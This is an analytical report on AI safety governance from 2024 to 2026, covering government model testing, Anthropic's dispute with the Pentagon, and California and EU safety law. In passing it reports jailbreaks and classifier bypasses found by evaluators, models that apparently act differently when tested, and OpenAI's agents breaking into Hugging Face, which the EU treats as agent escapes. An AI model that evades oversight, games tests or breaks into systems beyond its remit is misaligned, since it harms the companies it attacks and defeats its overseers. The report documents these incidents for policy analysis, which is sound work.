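In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust". They asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a set timetable, and to name its outside testers and the dates of their tests (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

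Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models underwent rigorous checks, including by UK AISI. In April, a senior product director had explained the missing card by calling the release "experimental", and said that Google had already run safety tests and would publish them when the model left that stage. This was a weak defence, because days earlier Google had given the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. Google told TIME that it had shared the model with UK AISI only after the release.

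Whether Google broke the Seoul commitments is less clear, because they set no date for reporting on a particular model. Even PauseAI's *Open Letter Background Information* alleges only that the late report violated the "spirit" of the promise to assess risks before deployment. The charge about outside testers is stronger, because signatories had promised to explain whether and how governments took part in assessing risks, and Google did not answer when reporters asked about this model. It answered five months after the release, when TIME was about to publish the letter. Public pressure probably prompted the answer, which came too late to help anyone decide whether to use the model.

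Other developers also released models without safety reports. OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1, arguing that the model was "not a frontier model". xAI had published none for Grok 4 by the time of the letter. When a company decides which models count as frontier models and which releases count as deployment, it can avoid a reporting promise without openly breaking it.

### How government testers got access

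Outside testing can fill some of these gaps, because an evaluator with access to a model doesn't have to rely on the developer's report. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute, now UK AISI, in November 2023, and four leading developers agreed at the Bletchley summit to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four developers had not yet provided this access. When Computer Weekly asked the responsible ministry whether it would make such commitments mandatory, a spokesperson replied that "the agreements reached in Seoul today speak for themselves".

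In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that provided for access to major new models before and after release, and for joint research on risks and ways to reduce them. The agreements were voluntary, and Executive Order 14110, then in force, gave officials no right to examine a model themselves.

In a typical test, evaluators build software that lets the model run commands, write programs and use other tools in an isolated computer environment. They give it a few practice tasks and check the results for technical faults that might hide what it can do. After fixing these faults, they run the full set of tasks and compare the model's scores with those of models already on the market.

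### The tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The two institutes first worked together on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. They tested the model's abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development. They also tested its safeguards and found that publicly known jailbreaks got past them in most cases. The institutes published their findings in November, after customers had been using the model for weeks.

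US AISI and UK AISI (2024) next tested a version of OpenAI's o1 during a "limited period of access" before the model's release on 5 December. The tests covered the same three areas of ability but not the safeguards. To test hacking, the American evaluators used 40 challenges from public competitions in which contestants break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Given ten attempts at each challenge, o1 solved 45%, compared with 35% for the best earlier model. Experts from the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency reviewed records of the attempts.

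The gap amounts to four challenges. Each of the two scores has a standard error of about eight percentage points under the formula the institutes used for uncertainty, so the lead was suggestive at best. The British evaluators found no lead on a separate set of 47 challenges. o1 solved 79% of those suited to a technical person without security training, while the best earlier model solved 90%. Both models solved 46% of the challenges at the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.

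These figures may understate what o1 could do. The early version had trouble using tools, and the evaluators spent much less on each task than they would have paid a person to do it. They wrote that testing with more time and resources could lead to clearer conclusions, and they warned against treating the results as a sign that o1 was safe or fit for release.

The institutes gave OpenAI their initial findings before the release. In its report on o1, OpenAI mentioned the government tests but left out the results, which UK AISI announced on 18 December, 13 days after the launch. No public evidence shows that either test changed a model or moved its release date. This is unsurprising for o1, since the hacking results gave OpenAI little reason to delay it.

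### Weaknesses that the companies fixed

Better evidence of an effect came in September 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with UK AISI and CAISI, the successor to the American institute. OpenAI described joint testing of its safeguards against biological misuse, as well as security tests of whole products. CAISI's evaluators found security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf, and OpenAI reported that it fixed them within one business day. OpenAI also strengthened its biological safeguards in response to UK AISI's findings.

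Anthropic had let both institutes test its safety classifiers at several stages of development. The evaluators found ways around them, and Anthropic fixed the weaknesses. In one case it redesigned part of the system because the problem was a whole class of attacks.

These accounts come close to proving that government testing led to safety changes, and such proof is rare. In each, a government evaluator reported a specific problem and the company then made a specific change. But both companies wrote their own accounts and had good reason to choose flattering examples, so the accounts don't show how many findings went unaddressed. The companies' staff or paid testers might also have found the same flaws later, but they had not yet done so, and an attacker might have found them first.

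### Whether testers need legal power

Critics of voluntary testing object that the testers depend on the goodwill of the companies they test. Evaluators who embarrass a developer may get less time with its next model. The slow start in Britain, the late access to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and SaferAI's finding that none of the 12 frameworks includes a promise to let outside evaluators report without interference all support this objection. Peter Kyle, later Britain's technology secretary, seemed to share this concern during the 2024 election campaign, when, according to TIME, he said he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests. By February 2025 the British government had reportedly delayed its plans for regulation to stay closer to the Trump administration's approach.

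Defenders reply that the realistic alternative in 2024 was no access at all, because neither British nor American law gave officials a right to test an unreleased model. Cooperation also gave evaluators things that are hard to demand by law, such as early versions of a safeguard and engineers willing to explain how it works. In return, the companies got help from people who knew how governments and criminals attack computer systems. OpenAI cited the agencies' "deep expertise in machine learning, national security, and metrology" (the science of measurement). Three more developers found the arrangement attractive enough to sign American agreements in May 2026.

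The defenders have the better case on safeguards, because a company usually wants to know about weaknesses in its safeguards and has good reason to invite people who can find them. The critics' worry is more serious on release decisions, because a company has much less reason to welcome a finding that could stop a launch. So far, however, the critics' evidence is about access. There is no known case up to the end of 2025 in which government testers found a serious danger and a company released the model anyway. But the public might not have heard of one, since the testers depended on the companies here too.

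*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites the finding by Bengio and colleagues that models can now distinguish a test from ordinary use and behave differently in each. Such a model may look safer than it is, even if officials have the legal power to test it and don't need the developer's permission. The paper proposes that developers show the evidence behind their safety claims to independent reviewers in confidence when publishing it would be dangerous. Reviewers could then check how a developer ran its tests, including whether the model had any way to recognise them.

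## January 2025 to March 2026: Washington presses for fewer restrictions on models

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, so developers no longer had to tell the government about their largest training runs. Over the next 14 months, federal officials mostly wanted fewer restrictions on models. Government testing of models for hacking and biological weapons risks continued, and there is little sign that developers did less safety work because of the change. Anthropic faced the strongest pressure. The Defense Department demanded that the company drop its limits on military use of its model, Claude, and tried to cut it off from defence work when it refused.

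### New orders and a new name for the federal institute

Three days after the repeal, Trump signed Executive Order 14179. It made American dominance in AI the aim of federal policy and required agencies to find and undo any actions they had taken under the old order that hindered this aim. It imposed no duties on developers, and no developer is known to have dropped a test or a safeguard because of it. Companies published more about safety that year, since the Seoul deadline for safety frameworks fell in February. But the government no longer received reports on models still in training.

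In March 2025 WIRED reported that federal officials had sent a new cooperation agreement to the outside researchers who worked with the US AI Safety Institute. The officials had dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills they expected of the researchers, and asked them to prioritize reducing ideological bias. They had also dropped work on tracing the origin of AI-made content. One researcher, speaking anonymously, feared that discriminatory models would reach the public unchecked. There is no public record of which projects the researchers stopped, if any.

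In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It was to be industry's main contact in government, test models under voluntary agreements, and look for security flaws in foreign models. Lutnick also wanted it to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American companies. Its tests would focus on risks that officials considered demonstrable, such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons.

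That work continued after the renaming. OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent a month later, in July, and CAISI's evaluators found security flaws in it, which OpenAI then fixed. The new mandate narrowed the institute's subject matter, away from fairness and misinformation, but kept the part of its work with the best evidence of improving safeguards.

### Neutrality as a condition of sale

In July 2025 Trump signed an order that allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. A model should give truthful answers and admit uncertainty, and it should be politically neutral, which the order explains mainly by condemning diversity, equity and inclusion. A supplier that breaks these terms may have to pay for removing its model. In its December guidance, the White House budget office asked suppliers for documents such as system cards and usage policies, and for a way for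 users to report biased answers.

OpenAI published a method for measuring political bias in its models in October 2025, and Anthropic published its own in November. The dates suggest that the order had some influence, though OpenAI's public rules for model behaviour had included taking an objective point of view since May 2024, more than a year before the order. Neither method makes a model harder to misuse. The order contributed to safety work only by getting agencies more documents about the models they buy, and most leading developers already wrote system cards.

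### The terms in dispute

The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, is much better documented because Anthropic sued. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Defence Department used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The department's security agency cleared Anthropic for top-secret projects after vetting it for 18 months. In July 2025 the company won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

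Anthropic controls the commercial version of Claude by training the model to behave as intended, running safeguards that detect and sometimes block harmful activity, and making customers accept a usage policy. Claude Gov had weaker controls. Its monitor recorded risk scores but could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores. Its usage policy allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks targets without a human decision. These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the department used the model.

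In autumn 2025 the department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. This is the clearest case in this period of officials getting a developer to loosen its limits, although the change may never have taken effect, because the two sides did not finalize the new contract.

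From December to early March, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, exchanged draft terms with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Their emails were polite, but both sides hardened their positions in public. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. Later that month, Amodei published an essay calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons in democracies.

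Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it working with the department's partners and other agencies, or he might force it to supply Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, the Korean War law invoked in Executive Order 14110. On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic could not in good conscience agree.

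The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Defense Department and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth followed with a post that ordered the designation and barred any company doing business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Anthropic received the formal designation, dated 3 March, on 4 March. On 5 March the Defense Department's chief information officer told staff to remove Anthropic's products from all the department's systems within 180 days. By then several civilian agencies, including the Treasury, had already cut off access.

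### Whether a supplier may limit lawful military use

The department argues that Congress and the courts determine what the military may lawfully do, and that within those limits the president and the officers under him choose how to fight. In its view, a company that adds its own prohibitions gains a say over military operations without answering to voters. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power", and his January instruction applied to every AI supplier.

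There is also a practical argument that commanders need to know in advance what a system will do, and that a dispute over the meaning of a contract is dangerous in the middle of an operation. Michael said that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a prohibition. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation that the existing terms clearly permitted. He argued that because outsiders cannot inspect a model's reasoning as they would ordinary computer code, the department would be relying on a "black box" made by a company it no longer trusted, and that the company could slip hidden biases into a future version.

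Amodei told the department that, based on its training and testing, Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be so grave. He also argued that AI allows surveillance of Americans in ways lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote existing law, so a promise to stay within the law would protect people less than it appeared to. He accepted that the department makes military decisions, said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

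The reliability argument is strong because the developer knows a good deal about how its model fails. It is weaker as a reason for a permanent prohibition, since the department tests each model before using it and could judge when one is ready. The surveillance argument is about what the law ought to forbid, and the department can fairly answer that Congress should decide that. The department could have ended the contract and bought from another supplier without settling either argument, and Lin agreed that it was free to do so. The lawsuits concerned the other actions the department had taken.

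### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws. Section 3252 of the military code lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems because "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert them. Anthropic challenged its designation under that law in California. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) covers similar risks from "any person", and challenges to actions taken under it go to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

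In California, Judge Lin suspended the presidential instruction, Hegseth's post and the Section 3252 designation on 26 March. Under her injunction, the department still did not have to buy Claude and could change suppliers. The government had already told her that the designation was much narrower than Hegseth's post. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department said that contractors could still use Claude for other customers, and even to write software for the military under a general licence.

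On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. She held that the government had punished the company for its speech, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misapplied Section 3252. That law does not let the secretary order contractors to stop all business with a supplier. The written justification was a four-page memo that Michael finished on 2 March, after Hegseth had announced the result. Michael warned in it that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic showed that it cannot reach a model once the department has installed it, and the government did not dispute this. The government argued instead that an update could be sabotaged.

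Other actions by the department were hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security under the Defense Production Act. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here" on a new contract. In April, government agencies were discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's next model.

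The D.C. Circuit was less receptive. On 8 April three judges refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while they considered it. They weighed what they called a contained financial risk to one company against having courts manage the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, two of them suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's loss of trust were reason enough for the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

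Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk on 25 September. FASCSA defines such a risk as the danger that someone may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, "or otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. The majority held that a developer manipulates a model by training it to refuse certain tasks, even if its motive is good (National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains this reading). The judges did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that they had "no quarrel" with the California ruling on the other law.

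Katsas pointed to tasks that Claude had refused for government users, and reasoned that a company able to enforce its contract through training might leave the military with a defence system that would "fail to engage". The known refusals are weak support for this. They occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve them. The government had also abandoned its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude Gov after installation (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). The remaining risk was that Anthropic might train a future version to refuse a task the department considered part of the contract. Any developer could do this, though most have not argued publicly with the department about which uses to allow.

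Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She wrote that Congress had been thinking of threats such as foreign sabotage, and hadn't meant the law for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, under the majority's reading a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands or risk becoming a national security threat. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

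The two courts also disagree about why the government acted. Lin saw retaliation for public criticism, relying partly on the National Rifle Association's case against Maria Vullo. The D.C. Circuit's majority held that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term it considered essential. The ultimatum of 24 February supports the majority's account of what triggered the designation, because Hegseth offered to drop the threat if Anthropic accepted the term. Lin's account better explains its severity. A refusal to sign is a reason to change suppliers, but it doesn't explain an order to every military contractor to stop trading with the company, or a memo that treated Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as an added risk.

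On Anthropic's right to a fair procedure, the majority found that the department had promptly told the company its reasons. Anthropic (2026) had said in its brief that it received the formal determination only on 19 March, ten days after it sued.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Seventeen former officials from both parties supported Anthropic and warned of a threat to all defence contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). A think tank aligned with Trump backed the Pentagon, citing Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of frontier models (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon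 In Anthropic Fight*). On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, arguing that the case raises no legal question of wide importance. The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

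### What the dispute did to safeguards

Anthropic kept its two prohibitions despite the government's pressure to remove them, but it lost the department as a customer. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the department expected to have moved all its classified AI work off Claude by October, and had begun to use versions of other frontier models tuned for the military. Anthropic's limits on Claude do not protect anyone from what the department does with other companies' models.

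Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars in 2026. More than a hundred business customers asked what the measures meant for them. The company made these estimates in a lawsuit where large losses helped its case, and the California injunction prevented much of the damage. Still, other developers could see the size of the threat. Thirty-eight people working in AI told the court that the measures would discourage professional debate about AI's dangers. The government replied that Anthropic was still speaking freely and that its valuation had risen. No other developer is publicly known to have dropped a safety position because of what happened to Anthropic, but a company that did so quietly would leave little evidence.

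The D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate" could matter more in the long run, because developers train nearly every frontier model to refuse some requests. The secretary must also find that exclusion is necessary for national security and that no milder measure is reasonably available, so the ruling does not make every such model a supply chain risk. But it leaves a supplier with less protection if the department objects to a refusal. Developers will probably respond by building a separate government version with fewer refusals, as Anthropic had already done. That would weaken the safeguards on models used for surveillance and war without changing those on models the public uses.

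### How OpenAI and xAI settled the same terms

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. Axios reported that month that xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work. OpenAI reached its own agreement within hours of the department's break with Anthropic. The contract language OpenAI published let the department use its models for all lawful purposes, but barred using them to direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy already required human control. After criticism, OpenAI added firmer wording against surveillance of Americans a few days later. Amodei told his employees that the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal was "safety theater", but he was writing about a competitor on the day Anthropic lost the department as a customer.

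In a July statement of principles, OpenAI described its limits more broadly. It said its contracts with the department do not allow mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On their face, these terms are at least as strict as the two that Anthropic defended. If they bind the department, then it has accepted restrictions from OpenAI, and its claim that no supplier may restrict lawful use is hard to sustain.

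The February wording suggests a way to reconcile the two. The department gives up nothing by accepting a prohibition that applies only where the law already requires human control, and the limit changes if the policy does. Anthropic wanted limits that would hold even if the law or the policy allowed more. Without the full contracts, outsiders cannot tell which kind of limit OpenAI has.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

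On 24 February 2026, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions had committed the company to stop developing more capable models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Semafor reported that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company instead promised to report regularly on the risks of its models and to publish a "roadmap" of the safeguards it hopes to build.

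Anthropic gave several reasons: evaluators often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one of the policy's thresholds, one company couldn't achieve the strongest security measures alone, and Washington had turned toward competitiveness and made little progress on federal safety rules. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense to stop alone while competitors continued.

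Critics thought Anthropic's new policy ended the idea that a lab would restrain itself. The newsletter Transformer titled its article *The end of voluntary pauses*. Chris Painter of METR, the testing organisation, had seen an early draft and welcomed the new reports, but he worried that without fixed thresholds danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm. A simpler objection is that a pledge to pause matters most when rivals are close behind, because that is when a company is most tempted to carry on, and the new policy releases Anthropic from its pledge in that situation.

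Despite the shared date, the evidence that the Pentagon forced the change is poor. In the negotiations Lin described, the department's demands were about how it could use Claude. The scaling policy governs which models Anthropic trains and releases, so weakening it would not have given Hegseth the term he wanted. Two days later, Anthropic publicly refused his demand.

Competition is the better explanation, since Kaplan gave it as a reason and Anthropic wrote it into its new condition for pausing. Government contributed by not setting a common rule that would have obliged Anthropic's rivals to stop at the same point, and by 2026 the company no longer expected one soon. This account relies heavily on Anthropic's own explanation, and an internal draft from before the dispute would be stronger evidence. SaferAI had already criticised frameworks that measure risk against competitors' models. If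 every leading lab adopted Anthropic's new condition, none would have a reason to stop while the race was close.

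## September 2024 to December 2026: binding safety rules in the European Union and American states

While the US federal government was dropping its demands on developers, California and the European Union were turning some of the industry's safety promises into law. California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act require the largest developers to write a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents. The laws make it harder for developers to release a model without a safety report, and they give officials a legal basis for questioning companies. But by December 2026 neither law had led to a publicly reported fine, and there was little evidence that either had changed how developers test or protect their models.

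### SB 1047 and the veto

California's first attempt at binding safety rules failed. SB 1047, introduced in February 2024 by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, would have required developers of the largest and most expensive models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm, hire outside auditors, and be able to turn off any model they directly controlled. It would also have imposed duties on companies that supplied the computing power for training. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, the governor and legislature would have appointed a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to govern the scheme.

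Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, supported the bill. Wiener argued that lawmakers usually act only after a technology has done harm. OpenAI and Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford, opposed the bill. CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, said it would have stifled innovation. Critics also feared that it would crush open-source AI, according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*. A developer that publishes its model weights cannot control what other people do with them. The bill partly addressed this concern by limiting the shutdown duty to models that the developer still controlled.

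Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) accepted that California could not wait for a catastrophe and might have to act alone if Congress did not. He objected mainly that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, even if nobody was using the model for anything risky.

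The first objection is reasonable, but the law Newsom signed a year later also selects models by computing power. That law imposed much lighter duties, which suggests he cared more about what the earlier bill demanded than about which models it covered.

### What SB 53 requires

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics, led by Li and others, to propose workable rules. Their June 2025 report favoured risk evaluations by outsiders, because developers did not always share information about their safety practices voluntarily. *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say* (Jackson, 2025) summarises the argument. Wiener's second bill, SB 53, nevertheless left out compulsory audits. It also dropped the shutdown duty and the state board. Anthropic supported the bill, saying that it would prefer a federal law but that AI would keep advancing before Washington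 agreed on one. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in President Biden's executive order, and counts later fine-tuning toward the total. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The law covers catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

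A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company sets its danger thresholds, what it does when a model reaches one, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased weights. It must also cover the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and the reasons for the change.

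A developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new frontier model. A large developer's report must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the role of outside evaluators. A system card with this information satisfies the law. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choice, a large developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Californian officials can therefore learn about a model before the public can use it, but only from the developer's own account.

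Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if someone is hurt, and property damage counts only when a catastrophic risk has materialized. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring counts if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happened outside a test designed to provoke it.

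In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in injured no one, so OpenAI probably did not have to report it. In September, Newsom asked experts whether the definition should cover loss-of-control incidents like this one (TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*).

The law also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks. A developer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a serious danger or a breach of SB 53. Large developers must offer an anonymous channel for complaints and give the person who complained monthly updates on the investigation. If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. These protections do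 not cover contractors or former employees.

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under the reporting rules, and the maximum is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company in the "large" group.

### The European rules, step by step

The EU's AI Act has covered general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. It places extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm across the European market. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses this risk. The duties apply even if the developer has small revenues or, as Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains, publishes the model's weights. The developer must test the model for weaknesses and misuse, reduce systemic risks, secure the model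 and its hardware, and report serious incidents.

Independent experts turned these general duties into a Code of Practice, which the EU published on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but following the Code is an accepted way to show compliance with the Act. The Code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

Suppose a signatory is training a model that turns out to be good at hacking. Once the company knows the model will pass the threshold, it has two weeks to notify the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. It must have a safety framework in place within another four weeks, and the Office gets an unredacted copy.

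The company then lists the risks, which must always include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. For cyberattacks, it tests what the model can do with the tools and effort a real attacker might use, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It compares the result with limits it set in advance, leaving a margin for error. If the risk is too high, the company adds safeguards and tests again, or withholds the model.

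The company must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find anyone qualified. The AI Office should have a report by the day of release explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. The company keeps monitoring the model after release. If the model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, the company has five days to report it, or two days if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted.

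The process is stricter than SB 53 because it prescribes which risks to consider and normally requires an outside evaluation. The company can release the model without waiting for the Office's approval, however, so the process is not a licence. The company still sets its own limit on acceptable risk, as it did under the Seoul commitments, but it now has to justify that limit to a regulator that can fine it.

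OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the Code. So did Mistral, which had never published the framework it promised at Seoul. Meta refused in July 2025, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter and complained that other parts, especially on copyright, would harm innovation. Both companies remain subject to the Act and must show in some other way that they meet the obligations covered by the parts of the Code they rejected.

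### Europe starts asking questions

For the first year the Commission could not enforce these duties. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and issue fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reported. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €20 billion in sales could pay up to €600 million. The Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the market.

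The Commission is still expanding its capacity to use these powers. It added 38 people to the AI Office that summer, according to Associated Press' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). In September it was building secure facilities to test advanced models itself (etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026)). Until those are ready, it depends heavily on information from the companies.

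The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One set required developers of some of the most advanced models to explain their safety measures, their use of outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. The other required more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data to supply them and explain how they follow copyright law. A company that gives incorrect or misleading answers risks a fine.

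By October the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' break-ins at other companies, and it sent further questions on 6 November. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told journalists in Lisbon that both companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires. But she did not know how many there had been or which had affected Europe, and she had learned of some from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She added that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing, which limits what a reporting duty can reveal.

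Both companies had replied by 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing the replies.

Any such investigation will have to settle whether the Act applies to models still being tested. Some lawyers say it covers only models on the market, because it exempts research and development. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who agreed that the rules do not apply during testing. The official argued that they start to apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, which would mean developers had no duty under the Act to prevent the escape beforehand.

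The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks from development as well as from use. The exemption is also harder to invoke for a model that customers can already use, and one of the two OpenAI models in the Hugging Face attack had already been released. But if the companies win on this point, the European rules will not cover some of the most serious incidents known so far.

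### New York, Illinois and the auditors

State legislators Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois wrote the main American laws. In September 2026 they jointly called on developers to agree on a pace for AI development that outsiders could verify, and said such an agreement should not replace government action (KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026)).

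New York's RAISE Act, like SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, but it gives them 72 hours to report instead of 15 days. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315, passed in 2026, was the first American law to also require an independent safety audit every year. An audit could test whether a company follows its safety plan, which readers of the plan cannot check. It is too early to know how good the audits will be.

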